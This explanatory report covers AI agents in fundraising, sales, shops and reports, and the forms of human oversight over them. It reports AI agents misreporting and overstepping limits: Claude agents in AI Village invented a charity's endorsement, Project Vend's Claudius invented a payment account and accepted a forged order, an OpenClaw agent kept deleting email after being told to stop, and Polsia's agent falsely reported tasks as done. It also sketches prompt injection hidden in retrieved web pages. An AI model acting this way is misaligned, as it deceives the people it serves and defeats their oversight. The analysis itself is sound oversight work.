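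As the simplest remedy, the person who writes the prepared answer can include all three growth rates and tell the agent to give them together. Lyzr's format already has room for them, since the proof contains the figures for both quarters. The agent may still drop the proof when it shortens a reply, so someone has to test for that too. The Next Web reports that Lyzr has built a simulation engine that can run more than 10,000 tests on an agent before launch. If those tests check only for invented facts, the 35% answer will pass every time, even though a half-truth to an investor can bring legal liability.

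### Finding investors and writing to them

Other fundraising agents look for investors and make the first contact. Lyzr proposes adding a research agent that reads funds' websites, LinkedIn pages, portfolios and interviews and writes a one-page briefing on each investor. Lyzr claims this saves about 30 minutes per investor.

Fundraisly, a competing tool, claims to analyze more than 300,000 investors. Its founder explains the method in Product Hunt's *Fundraisly*. The software first removes investors whose stage, region, sector or usual investment size doesn't suit the startup. It ranks the rest by their recent deals, because a fund's stated interests may be outdated or deliberately vague. It then searches the startup founder's Gmail, Outlook and LinkedIn connections for someone who could make an introduction. Fundraisly says it analyzes email patterns, such as how often two people write to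 each other and how quickly they reply.

Research agents can also pick up false information or hostile instructions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that an attacker may plant instructions in a document the model retrieves, and that the model may then follow them. A fund could, in principle, hide a sentence on its website telling agents to rank that fund first. A founder reading the site would not see it, but an agent might follow it.

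The agent then uses its research to write a personalized message. Metal, another vendor, sells a tool called Raise Agent that finds and ranks investors and drafts requests for introductions. Metal (2026) describes five steps: the founder states the task, confirms a proposed workflow, adjusts its settings, reviews the plan and lets the agent carry it out. Reviewing a plan gives the founder less control than approving each message, because a sensible plan to contact 50 logistics investors can still lead to a message that congratulates one of them on another fund's deal.

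Fundraisly goes further and offers to do the research, outreach and follow-up for the founder. It claims that investors open 60 to 70% of its emails and that founders average 20 to 40 qualified investor meetings in the first 90 days. An open is weak evidence of interest because some mail programs load messages automatically. The meetings would be much better evidence, but Fundraisly decides what counts as "qualified" and doesn't compare its customers with similar founders who did their own outreach.

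One commenter on the launch page worried that 200 badly targeted emails could damage a founder's reputation, because investors talk to each other. Fundraisly's founder replied that investors ignore and forget unsuitable emails, and that inflated metrics and misleading decks do the real damage. She is probably right that one irrelevant email does little harm. But an agent that writes personalized messages can repeat an inflated metric to hundreds of investors, which is a reason to check its messages carefully.

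Follow-ups need a rule for when to stop. Fundraisly says it spaces out its messages and stops as soon as an investor replies. If the software fails to match a reply to the original message, perhaps because the investor answered from another address, it may keep sending reminders to someone who has already said no.

Lyzr suggests using similar agents after the round closes. An investor relations agent would collect the latest figures, write the monthly update and send it automatically. Lyzr estimates that this would save four to six hours a month. However, a wrong figure would reach every shareholder at once.

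### Data rooms and slide tracking

Companies usually open the data room in tiers. An investor might see summary figures after a first conversation and customer contracts only once a deal looks likely. For founders who want more automation than Lyzr's own application form provided, the playbook describes a data room agent that "grants appropriate access level based on conversation". This is hard to reconcile with the playbook's rule that the founder decides "when to share sensitive info". A competitor posing as an investor could ask the agent convincing questions and get documents that a founder would have withheld after looking up the person's name.

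Tracking which slides investors read requires no AI. The company sends a link instead of a file, so the investor reads the deck on the tracking service's website, which can record each page view. DocSend's *Get x-ray vision into investor engagement with your pitch deck* (2023) advises founders to create a separate link for each investor and to require an email address from anyone who opens it. The founder can then see who viewed each page, for how long, how often they returned and whether they forwarded the deck. Visible, which sells a similar service, counts each viewing as a separate visit, according to Preuss's *How to view your deck analytics*.

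An agent can use this data to decide what to do next. Lyzr's proposed tracking agent scores investors on their conversations, emails and calls, and a score above 80 can trigger special treatment for a promising investor. A founder's agent could also use its next email to mention a slide the investor spent time on. Ellty, another tracking vendor, recommends doing this, although it reveals the tracking to the investor. It advises against quoting the exact number of minutes, which it calls "creepy".

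The vendors disagree about what viewing time means. DocSend treats it as a measure of interest and suggests that founders use it to decide whom to contact first. Ellty advises that a long time on one slide "means confusion, not interest". The investor may also have left the page open during a phone call. If the agent treats all viewing time as interest, it will direct the founder to the wrong investors, and the founder may not question the score because it looks precise.

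These links also let a founder change a deck after sending it. DocSend updates every link and presents this as a way to avoid sending "an apologetic email" with a new version. Ellty says investors won't know about the change unless the founder tells them. This is convenient for fixing a typo, but if the founder corrects a revenue figure, an investor who has already copied the old one into a memo will probably keep using it. If the founder has disabled downloads, the investor may also have no earlier version to compare with the new one.

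## Which other company tasks have been handed to agents, and what happened?

Companies have also used AI to draft reports for clients and to present their financial results, and in a few experiments, agents have written to strangers or run a small shop. AI that read a fixed script had little chance to go wrong, but agents that could choose their own words or prices invented endorsements, sold goods below cost and, in one case, almost agreed to an illegal contract. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the experiments, since researchers have more reason to publish an agent's mistakes than companies that depend on the agent do.

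### Reports and investment memos

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that checks whether welfare recipients meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report is dated July 4, 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist asked the department about several sources cited in the report that didn't seem to exist.

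Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, has released that inquiry and its letters to the firm. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and cited the article to support a point about software design, although the article argues against overly restrictive welfare conditions. According to Paoli (2025) in Fortune, the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

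Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. Just before delivery, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The client had agreed to the use of AI only for analyzing computer code. A language model completing a citation may fill a gap with a plausible title that looks like any other footnote.

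People at Deloitte put the tools' output into the report and sent it to the client themselves, so these tools weren't agents. Many founders would consider that arrangement safe, but the errors still reached the client.

In September 2025, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an October letter, its chief executive apologized to the client and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", without giving further detail (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if someone read the footnotes without looking up the sources, because a reference to a book that doesn't exist can still be formatted correctly.

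The client demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte did. The client also objected that Deloitte had blamed badly transcribed references and never mentioned AI, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause.

Deloitte delivered a corrected version in September and said its findings and recommendations hadn't changed. The client's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that it replaced the report again in February 2026. The formatting job had probably saved a few hours, but correcting it took seven months and a complaint from an outside academic.

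Newer products give agents a larger share of the analysis. In AlleyWatch's *CarbonAI Raises $12M to Help CRE Lenders Cut Underwriting Time* (2026), the founders of CarbonAI describe agents for companies that lend against commercial property. The agents take figures from leases and financial statements, enter them in the lender's model, draft the investment memo and monitor the loan after it closes. CarbonAI says its software traces every figure to a source document, logs each action and passes decisions that need judgment to the lender's staff.

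This kind of tracing would probably have exposed Deloitte's invented books, because there was no document to link to. Like a groundedness check, it wouldn't catch a memo that omits an awkward clause in a lease. CarbonAI, which sells the product, reports that early customers cut the time for core tasks by as much as 90%, which is the best result rather than the average. If some of that saving comes from analysts no longer reading the leases, the lender has also lost people who might have noticed the omission.

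### Executives' avatars

In 2025, the chief executives of Klarna and Zoom used AI avatars, video likenesses that speak for a real person, to present quarterly results. Klarna, a payments company, published an 83-second video in which a likeness of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, introduced itself as an AI avatar, according to Entrepreneur (2025). Klarna's results were good, with revenue up 15% to $701 million and a fourth consecutive quarterly profit.

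An avatar of Zoom's CEO, Eric Yuan, delivered his part of the presentation during the company's earnings call, and Zoom published the text among its prepared remarks. The script had Yuan say he was "proud to be among the first-ever CEOs" to do this. Zoom sells the avatar tool, so the presentation also advertised a product, much as Lyzr's fundraise did.

Both avatars spoke to investors, but neither company delegated much to them. Zoom had finalized the script before the call, and Klarna could watch its video before releasing it. Agent Sam wrote a new reply to each investor, whereas an avatar that reads a script can't improvise an answer about next quarter's revenue. If an avatar gave a wrong figure, the mistake would most likely be in the script, which finance staff can check line by line.

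The practice may be moving beyond prepared segments. An April 2026 headline on Fortune's *Klarna* page reports that Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, had his AI clone "lead" an earnings call. It is unclear from the headline whether the clone only read the opening remarks, which is roughly what Zoom had done, or also took analysts' questions. If it took questions, the bank let software make new statements to the market in its chief executive's name.

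### Emails to strangers

A sales agent chooses the recipients as well as the words. Polsia, for example, offers its customers an agent that finds leads and writes to them. Schneider (2026) reports in *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn* that several experienced founders and managers have questioned whether all this cold email has any value. A nonprofit experiment provides the most revealing evidence about what such emails contain.

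The nonprofit Sage built AI Village, a project in which several language models share a group chat, use computers and pursue goals that the organizers set. It started in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day and has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own email account, and nobody approved the messages before they went out.

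Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Some of the emails promoted a tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, was the only organization to reply, and it turned the agents down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and they repeated this in their own emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually claimed that the charity was deploying it globally. Sonnet 4.5 also credited Heifer with a loading-speed test of the tool that another AI agent had run.

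The organizers discovered this by comparing the emails with Heifer's replies and the agents' stored notes. Opus's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of "social proof", and did not address the contradiction. The organizers found no stated plan to deceive anyone, which matters for understanding the models, but a charity reading the email would still have been misled.

The agents also invented facts when they promoted a puzzle game, so one agent's misunderstanding can't explain the whole problem. Their emails were usually accurate at first but became inaccurate after five to ten. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. The only reason it recorded for the numbers was that "traction metrics" would "demonstrate relevance". Startups make the same kinds of claims to investors, who would have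 trouble checking them without access to the product's data.

Other models sent far fewer emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven, all truthful, while GPT-5 also sent seven but made up endorsements. This evidence is not enough to rank the models, since the Claude agents had also been mostly accurate at that stage of the game campaign. A founder who checks only a sales agent's first five messages could miss when it starts to invent customers.

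#### The Christmas emails

AI Village published its account in November 2025 but didn't stop the emails. On Christmas Day, the organizers told the agents to "do random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the message through the project's public records. The agent had found Pike's address in the details of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

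Pike was furious about this email because a machine had taken up his time with gratitude that nobody felt. He was angry even though the facts in it were not the problem, it was signed with the model's name, and it carried a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, got similar messages the same day. *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, an It's FOSS article, quotes a summary in which AI Village puts the total at "hundreds of unsolicited emails" and mentions complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov.

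Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited email. He admitted that the organizers should probably have done this during the poverty campaign. Willison first thought they should have disabled the email accounts instead, but realized that agents with a web browser could open new ones. A company that wants to stop an agent from writing to outsiders therefore has to restrict the agent's internet access as well as its mailbox.

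Willison thinks the false statements distract from the real problem, which is that the organizers let software contact strangers without human review. He is right that accuracy alone would not have satisfied Pike. For a company, though, a false claim about its customers is likely to do more harm than an unwanted email.

### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic gave an agent more commercial freedom in 2025, when it let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

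Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, limited the damage. Its employees restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler, and the agent, Claudius, had an email tool that couldn't send real messages. Claudius therefore couldn't email an order to an outside supplier, but it could promise a customer a price that lost money.

When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Customers talked it into discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and said it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

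A discount of that size can easily turn a profit into a loss. If the shop buys an item for $10 and prices it at $13, a customer with a 25% discount pays $9.75. The shop loses 25 cents on each sale before any other costs, so selling more increases the loss.

Claudius also gave customers and partners false information. For a time, it told people to pay into an invented Venmo account. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah and grew hostile when a real employee corrected it. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional home address and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Anthropic never found out exactly what set this off. The invented payment account was an inconvenience in an office shop, but an agent that made the same mistake in a fundraise could misdirect an investor's wire transfer.

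#### What better procedures changed

In the next phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before placing an order, and use a web browser to compare suppliers. Anthropic still gave it no means to pay, so it had to ask a person before buying anything.

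Anthropic also required the agent, Claudius, to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer who asked for it. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes. Over time, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

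It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the procedure, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. The employees who bought from Claudius also got tired of pressing it for deals. A company that copied only the procedure might see a smaller benefit.

Anthropic had less success with a second agent, Seymour Cash, which it appointed as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour shared many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

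The agents were still easy to lead into commitments they had no authority or legal right to make. One employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. It was ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts, Claudius also tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

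Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, and they found ways to get free goods. They produced an official-looking document in which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority. Claudius passed it on to Seymour, who accepted it, and everything in the machine was free again. Neither agent could reliably verify who was entitled to give it orders. A data room agent would face the same problem if someone claimed to be the founder.

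### Companies run by agents

The writer Evan Ratliff staffed a company, HurumoAI, with AI agents. His interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking covers why such agents need triggers to start work and conditions that make them stop, and why "be helpful" is a dangerous default for a bot that deals with outsiders. Claudius's discounts illustrate that danger, and Anthropic blames many of its agents' problems on training that rewards helpfulness. Ratliff's experience shows what can go wrong, but one company is too few to show how often it does.

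Polsia sells the same idea to the public. A customer describes a business, and the software sets up a website, a database, an email address and accounts for payments and advertising. It then works on the business every night and emails the owner a summary in the morning, the founder told Garfinkle (2026, *The one-person unicorn*). (Fortune calls him Ben Broca; other sources say Ben Cera.) More than 7,600 companies were running on Polsia in May 2026, according to Schneider.

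Owners can give Polsia's agent directions, but it doesn't wait for them. Cera told GTMnow that if the owner says nothing, the agent moves on to the next useful job, such as making the website easier to find in search engines. A system that requires approval before sending would stop until the owner responded. Cera accepts that some people find Polsia's approach frightening, but he argues that a mistake is better than an owner who gives up. That is reasonable for someone testing an idea in the evenings, although some of the harm from a mistake also falls on the people who receive the agent's emails or see its advertisements.

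Some customers have got useful work out of Polsia. Cera mentions the owner of a marketplace for laundry services who had been paying about $200 a month for software and got Polsia to build a replacement. At the time, Polsia charged a base fee of about $50 a month plus 20% of revenue, and this customer connected his own payment account to avoid the 20%. The example suggests that Polsia can build a working tool for an existing business. It is weaker evidence that an agent can start a business and find customers, since this owner already had both.

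Other users complained that Polsia had marked tasks as complete when it hadn't done them, according to Schneider, who is otherwise enthusiastic about the company. He also reports uneven customer service and cites a profile by the news site Rest of World of a factory safety trainer in China who spent about a quarter of his monthly salary on a subscription and got modest results.

A false completion report is a particular problem for this product because the owner follows the business mainly through the agent's summaries. If the morning email wrongly lists "replied to customer about refund" as done, the owner has no reason to check, and may first learn of the error from an angry second message from the customer. Each completed task should link to the sent email or payment record, so that the owner can verify it without asking the agent.

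Schneider believes Polsia is fixing such problems quickly. He says a feature called God Mode has greatly reduced the number of tasks that fail to run, though he gives no figures from before or after the change. God Mode lets users buy uninterrupted working time for their agents, so customers are paying extra to fix a fault in a service they had already bought.

Polsia shares figures only about its own business. Schneider reports annual recurring revenue of almost $10 million and says that 85% of customers stay into their second month, while Garfinkle says she is skeptical of AI startups' revenue claims in general. Even if the figures are right, they measure how many people pay to have an agent run a business. A better test would be how many of the 7,600 companies have earned more from their customers than their owners have paid Polsia.

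Cera also lets the agent deal with Polsia's own customers. According to GTMnow, the agent answers all his email and handles support, including refunds and credits, while he steps in for decisions that need more context. Refunds commit the company's money, though each one is small and a customer is unlikely to complain about getting too much. Cera also gives customers his phone number and asks them to text him when something goes wrong, so they can reach him without going through the agent. People who receive cold emails from Polsia's customer businesses may not have that option.

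It is hard to tell from these cases how many companies let agents deal with outsiders. To find out, researchers would have to ask firms whether their agents can send a message or agree to a price without approval. If they asked only whether firms use agents "at scale", they would count firms whose agents test software or sort invoices alongside firms whose agents write to customers. Even with the more specific question, managers could report only the errors they knew about. Deloitte, for example, learned of its invented sources from a journalist.

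## How much human oversight remains?

A company can have someone read every message its agent writes before an outsider sees it, or it can let the agent send messages on its own and keep only the ability to shut it off. Reviewing each message makes it much more likely that a founder will correct a wrong revenue figure before an investor finds it during due diligence.

### Five forms of oversight

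In the strictest form of oversight, the agent writes drafts and a person sends every message. A slightly looser form gives the agent access to the mail account but holds each message until someone approves it. The founder reads everything in both cases, but only the strictest form still works if the approval software fails.

Other companies require approval only for listed actions, such as sending any message about valuation, and let the agent do the rest on its own. When review happens afterwards, people read logs of what the agent has already sent. Under the loosest oversight, people keep only the power to stop the agent.

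Engineers have ranked automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, ARC uses five roles from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which classifies agents by the user's role while the agent works.

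An operator directs all the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant gives the agent advice and preferences but generally can't edit its output directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

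The roles don't match the forms of oversight one to one, because the roles describe a person's part in the whole task and the forms of oversight describe what happens to each message. For example, when a startup's agent queues its drafts for approval, a founder who rewrites them is a collaborator, one who sends back comments is a consultant, and one who clicks yes or no is an approver.

| Form of oversight | Closest role | When a person can catch a wrong figure |
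|---|---|---|
| A person sends every message | Operator or collaborator | Before the investor sees it |
| Approval before sending | Collaborator, consultant or approver | Before the investor sees it |
| Approval for listed actions | Approver | Before the investor sees it, if the message is on the list |
| Review afterwards | Observer | At the next review |
| Power to stop the agent | Observer | After someone notices a problem |

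Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that a more capable model doesn't force developers to choose a higher level of autonomy. They also warn that neighboring levels can carry similar risks. For example, an agent that can earn money on its own after a user gives a simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

A company can choose which actions to put on an approval list by asking how hard each one is to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated industries, treats this as separate from who authorizes the action. An agent's edit to a draft deck is easy to reverse and its email to an investor is not, whether or not the founder approved them. The work needed to reverse an action also matters, so a message to forty investors belongs higher on the list than a message to one.

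### Where Lyzr and Polsia fit

Lyzr combined several forms of oversight in 2025. Agent Sam answered most questions live, and staff observed without approving the replies. Lyzr says its software flags sensitive questions for a person before the agent responds, which amounts to approval for listed actions. The founders handled negotiations themselves.

Lyzr also advises founders to read their agent's logs once a week, but it doesn't say how often its own staff read Sam's. In its playbook, Lyzr tells founders to "Always keep yourself in the loop", but it also advertises an agent that can handle more than 50 conversations at once. Nobody can approve replies in 50 live conversations, so in practice staying in the loop must mostly mean reading the replies later.

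Much less is known about the 2026 round. The Next Web reports that the agent "helped draft" dozens of investment memos, which leaves it unclear who finished and sent them, and whether any went out unedited. nocode.tech's *An AI Agent Just Ran a $100 Million VC Fundraise* claims that people reviewed, edited and approved every memo and that the agent couldn't send memos itself. The article gives no source for this and ends by promoting a platform for supervising agents, so the claim needs confirmation from Lyzr.

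The claim is plausible, because reading the memos would have been manageable. If there were 50 and each took 20 minutes to check, the work would have taken about 17 hours. It is less clear how much oversight there was of the answers to more than 130 investors. The article describes "human sign-off at every decision point", but it also says the agent fielded investors' questions, and it doesn't explain whether a person approved each answer or whether answering counted as a decision.

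Polsia seems to have given its agent more freedom. Its founder, Ben Cera, said in a LinkedIn post, summarized in Chowdhry's *Polsia*, that the software handled the data room, investor briefings and due diligence, while he joined only the final calls. GTMnow adds that the agent screens investors' inquiries. Cera may never learn of an investor it wrongly screens out, and he could easily miss the error even if he reviewed a log of sent messages.

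Cera's level of oversight depends on who negotiated the terms, and accounts of this conflict. If the AI negotiated them, as Noqta (2026) reports, Cera was close to being an observer until the last step. If he settled them on the final calls, he was at least an approver.

Cera describes Polsia as having "one human" and "zero employees", so only he or an outside adviser could have reviewed the agent's messages. He has not published how many he read before they went out, or whether the software prompted him to approve any.

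To settle questions like these, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or setting, so giving a drafting agent an email account would require a new test. An investor could learn from the certificate whether the agent was able to send messages without approval, but not whether the founder read the messages before approving them.

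### How long does it take to check the answers?

If each of the 130 investors Lyzr counted asks 25 questions, the agent gives 3,250 answers. If a person needs two minutes to check each answer and the fundraise lasts eight weeks, checking them all takes about 108 hours over that period.

Reading everything would take 13.5 hours a week. Lyzr says that founders who answer investors themselves spend 10 to 15 hours a week on it, so a founder who read everything might save no time. This comparison understates the agent's benefit a little, because a founder working alone would probably not get through 3,250 questions in that time. Even so, a company can't review everything and also get the savings that Lyzr advertises.

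Requiring approval before sending would also remove the agent's other main attraction, speed. Lyzr gives the example of an investor in Tokyo who has questions at 2 a.m. and gets answers immediately, instead of waiting 12 hours for a founder in San Francisco to wake up. If the founder had to approve each answer, the investor would still have to wait.

A founder could instead read a random 10% of the answers, which takes about 11 hours. If 1% of all answers to investors are wrong, that makes about 32 wrong answers. The sample should contain about three of them, and the chance that it contains none is only about 3%. The founder would therefore almost certainly read at least one wrong answer and could learn that the agent makes mistakes, but about 29 wrong answers would remain unread.

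Random samples work less well when the same error is repeated. Suppose the agent has an outdated revenue figure and each investor asks about revenue once. In an average week, 16 investors get the wrong figure. A 10% sample of that week's answers has almost a one in five chance of including none of the 16 wrong ones, and the error then continues into the following week.

A founder would do better to read one answer to each of the 25 standard questions every week. This takes 50 minutes and catches any error that the agent repeats to everyone. It is likely to miss one-off mistakes, such as a wrong answer to an unusual question about a patent, so a careful founder would also read the answers to unusual questions.

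| Method over eight weeks | Answers read | Time | Wrong answers among them, at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 3,250 | 108 hours | About 32 |
| Random 10% | 325 | 11 hours | About 3 |
| One answer per standard question each week | 200 | 7 hours | About 2, plus any error repeated all week |

The frequency of review matters as much as the number of answers reviewed. With a weekly review, a wrong answer can go uncorrected for up to seven days, or three and a half on average if errors occur evenly through the week. Splitting the same number of answers into daily reviews takes about the same total time and cuts the longest wait to one day, but the founder would have to remember to do it every day during a fundraise.

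All these estimates assume that the reader notices every error. A founder who checks "MRR is $125,000" from memory may approve last month's figure. Two minutes is enough to compare a number with the accounts, but probably not to work out that a true figure is misleading about growth.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best measurements of how people supervise agents come from Anthropic and mostly concern programmers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analyzed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

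Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and the point where it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble, and argues that being able to intervene at the right moment matters more than approving everything. The figures fit that interpretation, but they could also reflect dropout. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a group that trusted it more from the start.

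Interrupting an agent is also much more useful when it is writing code than when it is sending email. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but a founder who sees it emailing the wrong investor can only prevent the next email.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions that its business customers' agents took. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example.

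These averages are reassuring about agents in general but are weak evidence about agents that raise money. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, whereas a fundraising agent spends much of its time sending messages it can't take back. Claude also made the classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see reviews in customers' own systems, so the true level of supervision may be higher or lower.

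Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. A founder who approves every email to the first ten investors would have the same problem with 130 investors.

Some of the oversight came from the agent's own questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. Asking helps when the agent has some sign that it is unsure, such as an ambiguous question from an investor. An agent that finds last year's revenue in a document labelled "current" has no such sign and will probably answer without asking.

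### The agent that lost its instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected the agent software OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and, according to Willison, added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting messages anyway.

Yue explained that the size of her inbox triggered "compaction", in which the software shortens the record of a long task to fit what the model can read at once. The shortened record no longer contained her instruction to wait. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction.

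Yue noticed and told the agent to stop. A screenshot that Willison describes shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. The agent carried on through all three messages. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Fortune writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database, in its title for *Incident 1542*, says only that it "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. The cause matters more here than the number of messages. Yue had chosen approval before action, the second-strictest form of oversight, but it was enforced only by a sentence in the model's input and ended when that sentence disappeared.

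A fundraising agent could fail in the same way. A founder might tell it to ask before sending anything about valuation, then test it on a few short conversations. In a real fundraise, one investor might ask questions for weeks, until the software shortens the conversation history and drops the rule. To find this fault in advance, the founder would have to test the agent on a conversation at least as long as the longest real one.

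An off-switch that works by sending the agent a message has a similar weakness, because the model has to read the message and act on it. A reliable switch works without the model, by ending the program or withdrawing the agent's access to the mail account. Someone also has to be awake to use it. If an agent answers investors in Tokyo while everyone at the company is asleep in San Francisco, nobody is likely to stop it before morning.

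### Putting approval outside the model

A company can avoid Yue's problem by having ordinary software enforce the approval. *Meet the brothers who turned a homegrown AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one such system, NanoClaw. Programmer Gavriel Cohen wrote it as a safer replacement for OpenClaw, and his company, NanoCo, now sells a version to businesses.

NanoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can write and test anything. Everything that enters or leaves passes through a single controlled route. The agent never holds the password or key for the mail account. A separate program, the gateway, stores these credentials and supplies them only when an action needs them.

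When the agent attempts a sensitive action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the system sends a person a card on Slack or WhatsApp with options to approve or reject it. No AI takes part in this step. If the agent has forgotten that it needs permission, the gateway still stops the request. Such a system would have protected Yue's messages if its list of sensitive actions had included deleting email.

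The company sets company-wide rules, and individual employees can make them stricter but not looser. This stops a salesperson from turning off approvals during a busy week. The restriction protects less in a startup, because the founder who finds approval requests annoying is often also the person who sets the rules.

Mixus, which sells agents to law firms, uses a similar design. Lawyers email a task to the agent and get back a marked-up contract or a cap table. According to Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), the software holds each document at fixed gates until a person signs off, and the emails record who reviewed and approved it. With such a record, Lyzr at least could answer the open question about its memos.

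A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent can sometimes use a web browser to bypass it, as the agents in AI Village could have done. NanoClaw's single route is meant to prevent this. Cohen concedes good arguments for the more common design, in which the sandbox holds only the agent's tools, but he says his own is easier for a security manager to understand.

The gateway also can't detect whether the person who approved a message checked it. A founder who sees the sentence "revenue is growing 35% month-over-month" on an approval card on their phone has little to check it against. If the card also showed the last six months of revenue, the founder could easily see that growth is slower than the message claims. Adding those figures would take almost no extra work, since the agent's software already has the data.

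### What if people approve everything?

The main objection to all forms of approval is that people get used to saying yes. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role, and participants at the Stanford meeting raised the same concern about Mixus.

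Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the objection with evidence that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless routine commands. So Anthropic hired a research vendor to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

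Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests. A founder who approves an agent's emails in batches of a hundred might well follow the same pattern.

A founder who read all 3,250 answers in the earlier example would spend 108 hours and, at the testers' average rate, catch four or five of the 32 errors. A founder's actual rate could be much higher, because the testers worked on projects that weren't their own and had nothing to lose, while a founder knows the company's revenue and has a strong reason to care whether an investor hears the right figure.

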